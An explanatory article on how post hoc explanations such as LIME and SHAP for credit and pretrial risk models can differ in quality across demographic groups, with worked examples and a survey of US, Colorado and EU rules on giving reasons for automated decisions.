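# Explanation quality when black-box models judge people: credit, criminal justice and unequal outcomes

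## How black-box predictions about people are made, explained and used

Lenders and courts in the United States use statistical models to predict whether a person will repay a loan, return to court or be arrested. Some of these models are black boxes, meaning that a person cannot trace how the inputs lead to the prediction, because the model is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. After a black-box model makes a prediction, a separate method can produce a post hoc explanation, usually a short list of the inputs that mattered most. Loan officers, judges, applicants, defendants and regulators may act on that explanation.

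Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Fairness via Explanation Quality* that if explanations are less accurate for one group, those who rely on them will make worse decisions about that group. This can happen even where the model predicts equally well for everyone. Many lawyers and regulators instead regard explanations as a protection, since nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Others, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, hold that high-stakes decisions should not rest on black boxes at all, however good the explanations.

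### A loan application

When someone applies for a credit card, the lender starts with their credit record. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit research centre wrote with a working group of banks, lists the usual inputs: payment history, the share of available credit already in use, the length of the credit history, the mix of accounts, and recent applications for credit. A model uses these to rank applicants by how likely they are to default, and the lender expresses the ranking as a score. In FinRegLab's example, a lender automatically approves applicants who score 700 or above, rejects those below 600, and looks more closely at those in between.

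Suppose the model puts this applicant's risk of default at 24 percent and her score falls in the middle band. An underwriter, the employee who assesses loan applications, then reviews her file and can accept or override the score. Explanations can appear at several stages. Before the model goes live, the lender's staff can use them to check that the patterns it has learned make sense. During the review, the underwriter's screen can show one beside the score. If the lender turns her down, US law entitles her to an adverse action notice, a statement of the principal reasons.

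Many lenders still use logistic regression, which combines inputs using fixed weights that an analyst can read directly. FinRegLab reports that more banks are becoming comfortable with machine learning. One popular method, XGBoost, can build thousands of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and add up their outputs. Some lenders use neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of intermediate calculations. Machine learning brought modest gains in FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), where models were up to 2 percent more accurate than logistic regressions on the same data and simulated approval rates rose by as much as 4 percent. Banks make little use of generative AI for underwriting because they doubt they can manage its risks there. This account is based mainly on large banks that build their own models. Nonbank lenders are more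 likely to run models with thousands of inputs.

### A pretrial risk assessment

After an arrest, a judge must decide whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. In many places the judge receives a risk score, commonly from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) found that 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts used the PSA. The PSA's nine inputs all concern age, the current charge and the person's record. Its point tables are published in *Public Safety Assessment* (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, 2020), so anyone can score a case by hand.

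For example, a 21-year-old might face a non-violent charge while another charge is pending, and have one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. On the scale for a new arrest, age adds 2 points, the pending charge 3, the conviction 1 and the missed date 1. The total of 7 converts to a score of 5 out of 6. On the scale for failing to appear in court, the pending charge and the conviction add 1 point each and the missed date adds 2. The total of 4 converts to a score of 4. The total on the violence scale is 2 points, too few to raise a flag.

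A local policy then matches the scores to release conditions, and the judge decides, as Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* describes. According to Utah Courts' *PSA FAQs*, the judge has the assessment within 24 hours of arrest and is free to depart from it, and prosecution and defence lawyers can use it in their arguments about release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to list the person's result on each of the nine factors alongside the score. Together with the point table, this list fully explains the score. For example, if this defendant had been 23, the new-arrest total would have been 5 points and the score 4.

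A high score still leaves considerable room for judgment. Severson and colleagues examined 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico districts. Among the people whom judges released, 92 percent of those in the lowest category for new criminal activity had no new arrest or charge, as did most of those in the highest category, about 60 percent.

Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues (2025) report in *Jurisdictional Resource Factors Influencing Adoption and Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* that courts are increasingly adopting such formulas. In *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026) found that comprehensive data on adoption are lacking and that judges often treat algorithmic recommendations as advice. The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) describes AI in this field as mostly conventional statistics, such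 as regression models.

Even a simple tool can be a black box if its owner keeps it secret. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, from the advocacy group EPIC, objects that court risk tools are often proprietary and that defendants cannot check the results. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The remedy depends on whether a tool is secret or complex. The owner of a secret point score could make it understandable by publishing one page of tables, but a lender could publish every tree in an XGBoost model and readers still might not understand it.

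### Who uses an explanation, and for what

An underwriter or a judge has to decide how much weight to give a prediction about a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts flu and shows sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can accept or reject the prediction using knowledge about flu and the patient that the software lacks. Similarly, if the explanation attributes a credit score mostly to two late payments, and the file shows that a bank error caused both, it makes sense for an underwriter to override the score, but only if the late payments really did drive it.

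The person judged, by contrast, needs a way to spot errors, contest the decision, or find recourse, meaning a change that would lead to a different decision next time. The wording of an explanation matters. FinRegLab observes that "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" would alert an applicant who has never missed a mortgage payment to an error, but might lead another to favour the mortgage over other debts that count just as much. Some true reasons offer no recourse, such as a past bankruptcy, which stays on the record for years whatever the applicant does.

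Auditors and regulators want to know whether, across many cases, the model relies on inputs it should not use and whether it treats groups differently. To find out, they need information that individual explanations do not contain, including which group each person belongs to. Severson and colleagues could not compare the PSA's accuracy across racial and ethnic groups because the records lacked race and ethnicity for 64.6 percent of their sample.

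An explanation that suits one of these users can fail another. FinRegLab gives the example of a rejected applicant whose four largest reasons for rejection are all late card payments, either over 30 or over 90 days late, on either bank or retail cards. A notice listing those four reasons would be accurate but nearly useless to the applicant. If the lender groups them into one reason, the notice can also list high credit use, large unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy. The applicant learns more from the grouped list, but an auditor studying how the model treats retail cards would want the original.

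### How LIME and SHAP explain one prediction

A global explanation summarises how a model behaves over all cases. One way to produce it is to train a surrogate model, a simple model that approximates the black box's predictions. Some lenders used to explain machine-learning models with a linear regression surrogate, but FinRegLab now advises against this for adverse action notices because the approximation is not accurate enough. A local explanation covers a single prediction. The two best-known local methods, LIME and SHAP, produce feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each input pushed the prediction up or down.

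LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a simple linear model, called a surrogate, around a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the black box on each, and fits the surrogate to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. In a simplified version of the credit card example, only two inputs matter. The applicant uses 95 percent of her available credit and has two late payments, while a typical applicant uses 30 percent and has none. Each input can keep her value or take the typical one, so there are four possible versions of her. In this example, the weight halves with each input that changes.

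| Credit use | Late payments | Black box: risk of default | Weight | LIME's linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 24% | 1 | 23% |
| 95% | 0 | 12% | 0.5 | 14% |
| 30% | 2 | 8% | 0.5 | 10% |
| 30% | 0 | 5% | 0.25 | 1% |

The straight-line formula with the smallest weighted squared error starts at 1 percent and adds 13 points for high credit use and 9 for the late payments, and these two additions are the explanation. With dozens of inputs, the software cannot try every combination, so it draws copies at random (Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in one timing test) and keeps only a few inputs in the final formula.

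*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. SHAP starts from a base value, here the typical applicant's 5 percent risk, and adds the real inputs one at a time. If credit use comes first, it raises the risk by 7 points to 12 percent, and the late payments then raise it by 12 points to 24 percent. In the opposite order, the late payments add 3 points and credit use adds 16. SHAP averages each input's contribution over the two orders, so credit use gets (7 + 16) / 2 = 11.5 points and the late payments get (12 + 3) / 2 = 7.5. Added to the base value, these contributions equal the predicted risk of 24 percent.

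Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up a prediction meets three conditions. The numbers must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get zero, and an input that has a larger effect in one model than in another must not get a smaller number in the first model. Ten inputs can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually approximates the numbers. The base value depends on a reference group, which the proof does not specify. Plugging in a typical applicant, as above, is a shortcut for averaging over many real ones. FinRegLab reports that many lenders use approved applicants as the reference group, while others use everyone who applied. These two choices can produce different reasons for the same person.

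Neither method shows how much this applicant's risk would fall if she changed something. Removing the late payments would lower it by 12 points, from 24 to 12 percent, but LIME attributes 9 points to them and SHAP 7.5. In this model, the two problems together add more risk than the sum of their separate effects, and any method that gives each input a single number has to split the joint effect somehow.

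### Four measures of a good explanation

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. In the example, LIME's formula is off by 1 point for the applicant herself and by 4 points for the typical applicant. Such a gap is common because LIME fits its formula to be accurate near one case, and the formula may be badly wrong further away. SHAP's numbers add up to the prediction by construction, but this alone does not establish fidelity, because many other pairs of numbers also add up to 19. Fidelity does not measure whether the model is right about the world. An explanation of a bad prediction shows what went wrong if it is faithful, but can make the prediction look sound if it is not.

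Dai and colleagues also consider three other properties. Stability means that similar cases get similar explanations. If an applicant with 94 percent credit use and the same two late payments got a very different list of reasons, at least one of the lists would be suspect. Consistency means that repeated runs on the same case give the same explanation, which methods that draw random samples, such as LIME, do not guarantee. Sparsity means that the explanation names few inputs. Short lists are easier to understand, and US guidance discourages notices with more than four or five reasons, but a list can be short because it omits something that mattered. Dai and colleagues do not treat a difference in sparsity between groups as a fault in itself, because the model may rely on more inputs for one group.

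### Groups, proxies and gaps

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Leaving one out of a model is easy. The PSA does not use race, ethnicity or geography, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). A proxy feature, which is correlated with a protected attribute but is not one itself, is much harder to avoid. Length of credit history is a plausible example, since FinRegLab notes that people with little or no credit record are disproportionately young, on low incomes or from households of colour.

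Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The lender's model has no information about group membership. In both groups, it recommends approval for 70 percent of people with a long credit history and 20 percent of people with a short one. In group A, 80 people have long histories, so the model recommends 56 + 4 = 60 approvals. In group B, only 50 people do, so it recommends 35 + 10 = 45. The demographic parity gap, the difference between groups in the share of people who receive a given prediction or decision, is 15 percentage points.

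A gap of this kind does not settle whether the model is unfair, because the groups may differ in how often they repay. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review proofs that several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold when such rates differ. The gap in predictions can also differ from the gap in decisions. If underwriters review the rejections and overturn five in group A and none in group B, the lender approves 65 people from group A and 45 from group B. The gap in decisions is then 20 points, though the model's recommendations still differ by 15.

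## The view that uneven explanations add to unequal outcomes

If underwriters overturn five of a model's rejections in one group and none in the other, they widen a gap that already existed in the model's recommendations. Prejudice could cause this, but Dai and colleagues point to a cause that doesn't require it. If the explanations shown to underwriters are more accurate for the first group, the underwriters will notice more of the model's mistakes in that group.

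The concern is mainly about predictions about people. When explanations help shape decisions, worse explanations for one demographic group can lead to worse outcomes for that group becoming "baked into the technical system". By contrast, suppose a factory uses a model to predict which pumps will fail. If the explanations are less accurate for old pumps than for new ones, engineers will miss more faults in the old pumps and the factory will lose money, but no demographic group will have been treated unfairly.

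An audit of the model's predictions would not reveal uneven explanations. Popoola and Sheppard describe fair outcomes and fair explanations as partly independent, so that a model can have one without the other.

### From a misleading explanation to a wrong diagnosis

Dai and colleagues illustrate the argument with a hospital where a model helps doctors diagnose patients but relies on medically irrelevant inputs, such as the hospital's name and the patient's zip code. For male patients, the explanations accurately show this, so the doctors distrust the model and use their own judgment. For female patients, the explanations wrongly name fever and heart rate, which look like good medical reasons, so the doctors accept the predictions and misdiagnose more women than men.

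On this view, when a model's explanations are worse for one group, people are less able to spot its errors about that group, so they make worse decisions about its members and outcomes become more unequal. Researchers can measure the first step, the difference in explanation quality. Dai and colleagues found such differences between groups in some of the cases they tested, as did Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. Biased training data need not be the cause. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, found gaps between sentences about men and women even in language models they had trained from scratch on a balanced dataset.

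The next step in the argument is less secure, because a faithful explanation exposes a mistake only if the reasons it gives look wrong. A zip code looks odd in a diagnosis, but two late payments look like a sensible reason to refuse a loan, even when the applicant would have repaid it. The argument also depends on the unfaithful explanation being reassuring. If it named the zip code when the model had used fever and heart rate, the doctors would distrust a sound prediction, which is a different error from the one in the example.

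For uneven explanations to add to unequal outcomes, the decision-maker must also be free to act on them. If a lender automatically rejects everyone who scores below 600, no underwriter reads an explanation before the decision, so its quality cannot change the result. The extra errors must also do harm. Some of the mistakes an underwriter misses are approvals, so a group with worse explanations could get more loans, including some that its members cannot repay.

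The argument does not determine which group loses. Dhaini and colleagues reverse the hospital example. In their version, a system misdiagnoses a man and a woman with identical symptoms, and the explanation reveals the error for the woman but hides it for the man. *In bias we trust?* (Zewe, 2022), an MIT News article about the work of Balagopalan and colleagues, describes women whom an admissions officer might wrongly reject.

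Explanations can also harm the people who receive them. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five large language models turn SHAP values into plain-language explanations for people a predictive model had rejected. In the German Credit data, which covers loan applications from the 1970s, having no known savings could count in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheaper language models, always presented such counterintuitive values wrongly. An applicant who believed its explanation might change something that had helped them. Van den Bulck and colleagues did not study how applicants respond, so this harm remains conjecture.

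### Fidelity, stability, consistency and sparsity

The hospital example concerns fidelity, but Dai and colleagues also consider the possible effects of gaps in the other three properties. They describe this discussion as preliminary and call for studies with human subjects.

If explanations are less stable for women than for men, two women with nearly identical files might get different reasons while two similar men get the same ones. A doctor who noticed this could come to rely on the model more for men than for women, rightly or wrongly. Dhaini and colleagues add that unstable explanations are more vulnerable to errors in the data, so a small mistake in someone's file could change the reasons given.

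Consistency matters when a careful user runs the explanation method several times and uses the explanation only if the results agree. Suppose the results agree for 90 percent of men and 60 percent of women. The user will then use explanations more often for men, even if every explanation that passes the check is faithful. Whether this disadvantages women depends on whether the explanations improve decisions.

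A gap in sparsity means one group's explanations name more inputs and take more effort to read. A hurried loan officer might stop after the first two reasons. Dhaini and colleagues expect the gap to matter more to laypeople than to developers.

The remedy also depends on the type of gap. According to Dai and colleagues, a gap in fidelity or consistency always indicates that the explanation method is creating or amplifying a problem. A gap in stability or sparsity may instead come from the model, which could, for example, be less stable for one group.

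### How large the effect could be

The following example uses invented numbers. A lender's model is wrong about 10 percent of people in each of two groups. Its explanations are faithful for 95 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B, whether or not the prediction is right. Loan officers catch half of the model's errors when the explanation is faithful and a fifth when it is not.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
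|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 100 | 100 |
| Errors with a faithful explanation | 95 | 80 |
| Errors officers catch with a faithful explanation | 47.5 | 40 |
| Errors officers catch with an unfaithful explanation | 1 | 4 |
| Errors that remain | 51.5 | 56 |

Group B has 4.5 more uncorrected errors per 1,000 people, although the model is equally accurate for both groups. The difference is the product of the error rate (0.10), the fidelity gap (0.15) and the increase in the share of errors that officers correct when the explanation is faithful (0.30), which comes to 0.0045.

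Because these numbers multiply, the harm is small if any one of them is small. With a fidelity gap of 3 points instead of 15, the extra errors fall to 0.9 per 1,000. If officers ignore the explanations, or catch errors equally well with bad ones, there are no extra errors. If officers review only 40 percent of applications and the lender decides the rest automatically, the figure is 1.8 per 1,000 applicants. In the original example, giving group B explanations as good as group A's would still leave 51.5 of its 56 errors.

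The calculation also leaves out correct predictions that officers wrongly override. These could matter a great deal, because the model is right nine times as often as it is wrong. If officers override 2 percent of correct predictions when the explanation is faithful and 5 percent when it is not, group B has about 4 more wrong decisions per 1,000 (0.90 × 0.15 × 0.03), which nearly doubles its disadvantage. But an unfaithful explanation that looks reassuring could make officers less likely to override, as in the hospital example. If the two rates are reversed, group B has about 4 fewer wrong overrides per 1,000, and its disadvantage almost disappears.

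### When an auditor studies the surrogate

An auditor who cannot interpret a black-box model may examine a surrogate model instead and conclude from the surrogate's predictions that the black box treats groups more equally than it does. Balagopalan and colleagues proved a theorem that gives the exact size of this mistake.

Let B(x) be the black box's prediction for person x and E(x) the surrogate's. The residual error is the difference, E(x) − B(x), which is positive when the surrogate's prediction is too high. The theorem is:

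surrogate's demographic parity gap − black box's demographic parity gap = mean residual error in group A − mean residual error in group B

Each surrogate prediction equals the black box's prediction plus the residual error, so the same holds for the averages within each group. Subtracting group B's averages from group A's proves the result.

Suppose the black box approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, while the surrogate approves 57 and 45 percent. The mean residual errors are −3 points in group A and +5 in group B, a difference of −8. The real gap of 20 points therefore appears as 12 in the surrogate. An auditor who relies on the surrogate and investigates only gaps of 15 points or more would not investigate this model.

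As Balagopalan and colleagues note, the theorem concerns signed errors, which can cancel out. Fidelity in the ordinary sense counts errors regardless of direction. A surrogate that disagrees with the black box about 5 percent of people in each group has equal fidelity for both. But if all its errors in group A are rejections and all its errors in group B are approvals, it shows approval rates of 55 and 45 percent instead of 60 and 40, so the gap appears to be 10 points instead of 20. A surrogate could also be wrong about a fifth of group B and still show the right gap, if its false approvals and false rejections balance. An auditor therefore needs to check the direction of the errors as well as their number.

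The theorem also does not help in judging SHAP's attributions. They always add up to the prediction, so the residual errors are zero and the two gaps match, whether or not the attributions give weight to the right inputs.

### A simulation of law-school admissions

To estimate the effect on decisions, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a model's prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam, along with an explanation. The officer admits applicants who seem likely to pass and does not know their sex. The data came from real law students, among whom men and women passed at equal rates.

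The simulation held average fidelity at 85 percent and varied the largest gap between that average and the fidelity for either sex from 0 to 15 points. At the widest setting, with groups of equal size, explanations would be faithful for 70 percent of one sex and all of the other. Larger fidelity gaps produced larger differences between the sexes in how often the officer decided correctly. Balagopalan and colleagues calculated that unequal explanations alone would cause over 200 wrong decisions among the 60,000 or more people who apply to US law schools in a typical year, or roughly 3 per 1,000.

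The result depends on how the officer reacts to explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues took the figures for good explanations from an experiment in which people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. They assumed the figures for poor explanations and argued that the assumptions were reasonable.

| Officer's chance of a correct decision | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
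| Model is right | 93% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 65% | 68% |

On these figures, a poor explanation makes the officer slightly better at catching the model's errors, which is the reverse of what happens in the hospital. The harm comes entirely from the officer overruling correct predictions. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, the officer decides correctly in about 90 percent of cases with a good explanation and 88 percent with a poor one. If the model were right only half the time, poor explanations would do no harm.

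The simulation therefore supports the conclusion of Dai and colleagues but not their account of how the harm arises. It also fits poorly with Balagopalan's comment to Zewe that "people might incorrectly trust predictions more for some subgroups than for others", because poor explanations in the simulation lead the officer to trust predictions too little. Once the simulation assumes this behaviour, some gap in decisions follows by arithmetic. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that they made strong assumptions and say that studies with real users must test the result. Such studies would have to establish whether people trust predictions too much or too little, as well as how often they err.

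### Equal explanations can be equally bad

One way to equalize explanation quality between two groups is to make the better explanations worse. In the invented lending example, a lender could add noise to group A's explanations until only 80 percent were faithful. This would close the fidelity gap, but group A's uncorrected errors would rise from 51.5 to 56 per 1,000 and group B would be no better off.

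Balagopalan and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Research on fair classification has found that forcing equal performance tends to leave every group worse off, and they expect a similar trade-off between closing the fidelity gap and keeping overall fidelity high. They suggest that in such cases it may be better to choose the explanation method with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group. Under that rule, the lender has no reason to lower fidelity for one group just to close the gap. The rule would favour a method that is faithful for 92 percent of group A and 85 percent of group B over the original method, with its 95 and 80 percent. Uncorrected errors would then fall by 1.5 per 1,000 in group B and rise by 0.9 per 1,000 in group A.

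Some methods can sometimes narrow gaps in explanation quality without making anyone's explanations worse. When Balagopalan and colleagues retrained explanation models to do better on difficult cases or smaller groups, they narrowed some gaps without significantly changing overall fidelity. Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 differences between groups in how faithfully language models conveyed the SHAP numbers, and none came from the two most expensive models, which made few errors for any group. But a lender that cannot afford such models, or that runs a small model on its own machines to protect customers' data, may give all its applicants less faithful explanations.

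### Differences that come from the model or the person

Unequal explanations can also be truthful. Suppose a credit model uses two inputs for people with long credit histories and six for people with short ones. If more people in group B have short histories, their explanations will be longer on average. This gap in sparsity is harmless, but cutting every explanation to two reasons would create a harmful gap in fidelity, because many of group B's explanations would lose four real reasons. Dai and colleagues accept this point and treat a sparsity gap as a clue about the model. Longer explanations still take more effort to read, but a lender can reduce that effort by grouping related reasons, as in FinRegLab's example of the late card payments.

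Popoola and Sheppard define explanations as fair if people who match on every feature relevant to the task receive the same range of explanations, whatever their group. The longer explanations for people with short credit histories would be fair by this definition, provided that length of history counts as a relevant feature and not as a proxy for group membership.

Van den Bulck and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that differences arising from a person's own record can be legitimate, but generally not those that arise only because the person's race or sex was disclosed to the language model. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained law-school rejections, 38 percent of its explanations for non-white applicants and 12 percent of those for white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no part. Explanations were limited to 250 words, so these disclaimers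 left less room to explain the decision. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 15 percent of the features outside the top three when the researchers disclosed race, and 28 percent when they withheld it.

Comparing only people with similar characteristics can miss unfair differences between groups. In data on employees in Saudi Arabia, a predictive model counted one to five years of work experience in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini said it counted against them in 37 of 39 cases. The error did not depend on the employee's sex, so a comparison of men and women with the same experience would find nothing unfair. Yet 53 percent of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26 percent of the men. As a result, GPT-4o mini correctly explained whether the most important feature counted for or against the employee for 70 percent of men and 37 percent of women. If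 misleading explanations cause bad decisions, as Dai and colleagues argue, this overall difference is what matters, even though the language model treated matching men and women alike.

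## The view that explanations protect the people being judged

Dai and colleagues worry mainly about explanations that underwriters or doctors read before they decide. The person being judged sees an explanation only after the decision, if at all, and a flawed one may be all they get. Many lawyers, regulators and consumer groups start from that person's position and believe that anyone who uses a model to decide about people owes them reasons, and that a bad explanation is grounds for demanding a better one.

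### What people can do with reasons

Explanations most clearly protect people when the data about them are wrong. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress on 1,001 people who had checked their credit reports with expert help. About 26 percent found at least one error that could matter to a lender, and 13 percent saw a credit score change after they disputed the errors. For 5 percent, the change was large enough to move them into a lower-risk tier, which can mean a cheaper loan. These people checked because a study asked them to, but an applicant who learns that she was rejected because of two late payments has her own reason to check and knows which entries to look at first.

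A decision can be open to challenge even when the data are right. An applicant's late payments, for example, may date from a month in hospital, which a human reviewer could take into account but the model could not. If nothing is wrong and nobody will reconsider, the applicant can still ask what would have to change to get a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2018) describes much the same purposes for explanations, including helping people contest decisions and learn what would have to change.

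Reasons may also expose discrimination, but a single notice seldom will, because the applicant cannot see how the lender treated other applicants. A duty to give reasons seems more likely to deter discrimination than to expose it. When Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to include a general duty of this kind, the Senate committee argued that lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Whether an explanation can prove that a model does not discriminate is a separate and harder question.

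*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) points out that European data protection law requires of automated systems roughly what people already ask of one another, which is to justify their decisions to some extent. Difficulty putting a hunch into words would not excuse a loan officer who refused to give any reason.

Explanations can protect a group even when they are less accurate for that group. The invented lender's explanations are faithful for 95 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B. Suppose that, of every 1,000 rejections in each group, 100 result from a wrong entry in the file, and that half of the people affected spot the error if their notice is faithful, while none do if it is not. Then 47.5 people in group A and 40 in group B get their files corrected. Abolishing the notices would close the gap of 7.5, but group B would lose all 40 corrections.

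The sum leaves out any harm from the unfaithful notices, which go to 200 of the 1,000 people in group B. Some of them might spend money fixing something that didn't affect the lender's decision. If that harm were large enough, sending no notice could be better than sending an unfaithful one. But Dai and colleagues' argument doesn't call for withholding explanations, and someone who accepts all of it can still want the lender to find a method that works for group B.

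### What US lenders must tell a rejected applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender rejects her, it must either give its specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

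The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. A lender may not drop a principal factor because it looks odd, so if the age of an applicant's car lowered her score, the notice must list the car's age. Fidelity is therefore a legal duty for US lenders as well as a research measure, although the regulation sets no numerical threshold for it.

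The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to black-box models in two circulars. In the first, in 2022, it concluded that a lender cannot use a complex algorithm if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check the approximation, and may not be able to with less interpretable models. In the second, in 2023, the bureau warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on its sample form. If an algorithm rejected someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

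The duty to give specific, accurate reasons comes from the Act, the regulation and the commentary, which the bureau's circulars only interpret. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025 and has withdrawn others since, so lenders and applicants would be unwise to rest a case on a circular alone. Applicants can also enforce the Act themselves by suing for their losses and for punitive damages.

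The bureau has, however, reduced what applicants can do with some of the reasons they are given. In November 2025 it proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. Under that doctrine, a neutral criterion could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender had no sufficient business need for it. The proposal did not change the duty to give reasons. By June 2026, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*, the bureau had rolled back its fair-lending rule and was withdrawing a 2020 advisory on credit programmes for underserved communities because the rollback had made it outdated.

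If a notice gives "length of credit history" as the reason, an advocacy group might show that this input disadvantages young or minority applicants. Under the bureau's proposed reading of the Act, that pattern alone would not establish a violation. Someone would have to show that the lender treated the group differently on purpose, for instance by choosing the input as a stand-in for race. The notice would therefore be less useful for exposing discrimination, even though it would be just as accurate.

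Bank supervisors are still concerned about proxies. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in underwriting, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The article adds that a rejected borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained her rental history. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must name the company that supplied it, so she knows where to send a dispute.

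### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but never put it into effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes as centred on transparency and consumer rights. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

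Colorado's law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about credit, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the organisation that used the tool has 30 days after an adverse decision to send the person a plain-language description of the tool's role. The person can then correct false data, but not scores or predictions, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* (2026). They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, but the organisation must provide a human review only where that is commercially reasonable.

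The attorney general's rules contain much of the detail. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required organisations to give specific principal reasons and treated any that could not explain them accurately as in breach. It accepted "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. If a score was among the principal reasons, the organisation also had to disclose the score and identify the personal data behind it. The department has since adopted a revised version. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that this version also covers decisions about existing loans.

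Rejected loan applicants will still get their reasons under federal law. The August draft let a lender send its usual adverse action notice as long as it added information about the tool, the data and the applicant's new rights. AFSA (2026), the lenders' trade association, objected that lenders would have perhaps two months to draft the extra disclosure and build it into their systems.

The right to human review is the more important addition, and it depends on explanation quality. As amended by the Senate on 6 May, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) prohibits reviewers from defaulting to the tool's output and requires that they have enough information to understand the principal factors behind it. With a black-box model, that information will usually come from a post hoc explanation. If the explanations are less faithful for group B, reviewers will have worse information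 when they consider group B's appeals, and the review will have the same flaw as the original decision.

Enforcement is light. The law creates no new right for individuals to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that businesses could not plan around the attorney general's promise to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Consumers might instead complain that the promise is too lenient, since most bad notices are probably neither egregious nor intentional. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

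### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and lawyers spent years arguing over whether it contains a right to an explanation. The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but the phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in a recital, which is not legally binding. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Goodman and Flaxman found such a right in the text, Wachter and colleagues denied that it existed, and Selbst and Powles replied that the regulation's various rights together required explanation in practice.

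An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a ten-euro phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in case C-203/22, that people in CK's position are entitled to an explanation of the particular decision. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the calculation does not meet that standard.

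The Court also suggested that a company might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it comes close to stating the person's recourse. Under the ruling, a company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. In Colorado, by contrast, the organisation may withhold a trade secret if it tells the consumer it has done so.

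The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Under the Court's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, this also includes a credit agency's score when the lender gives it a determining role. Since 20 November 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive has also given borrowers rights whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing. They can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and have the lender review the decision.

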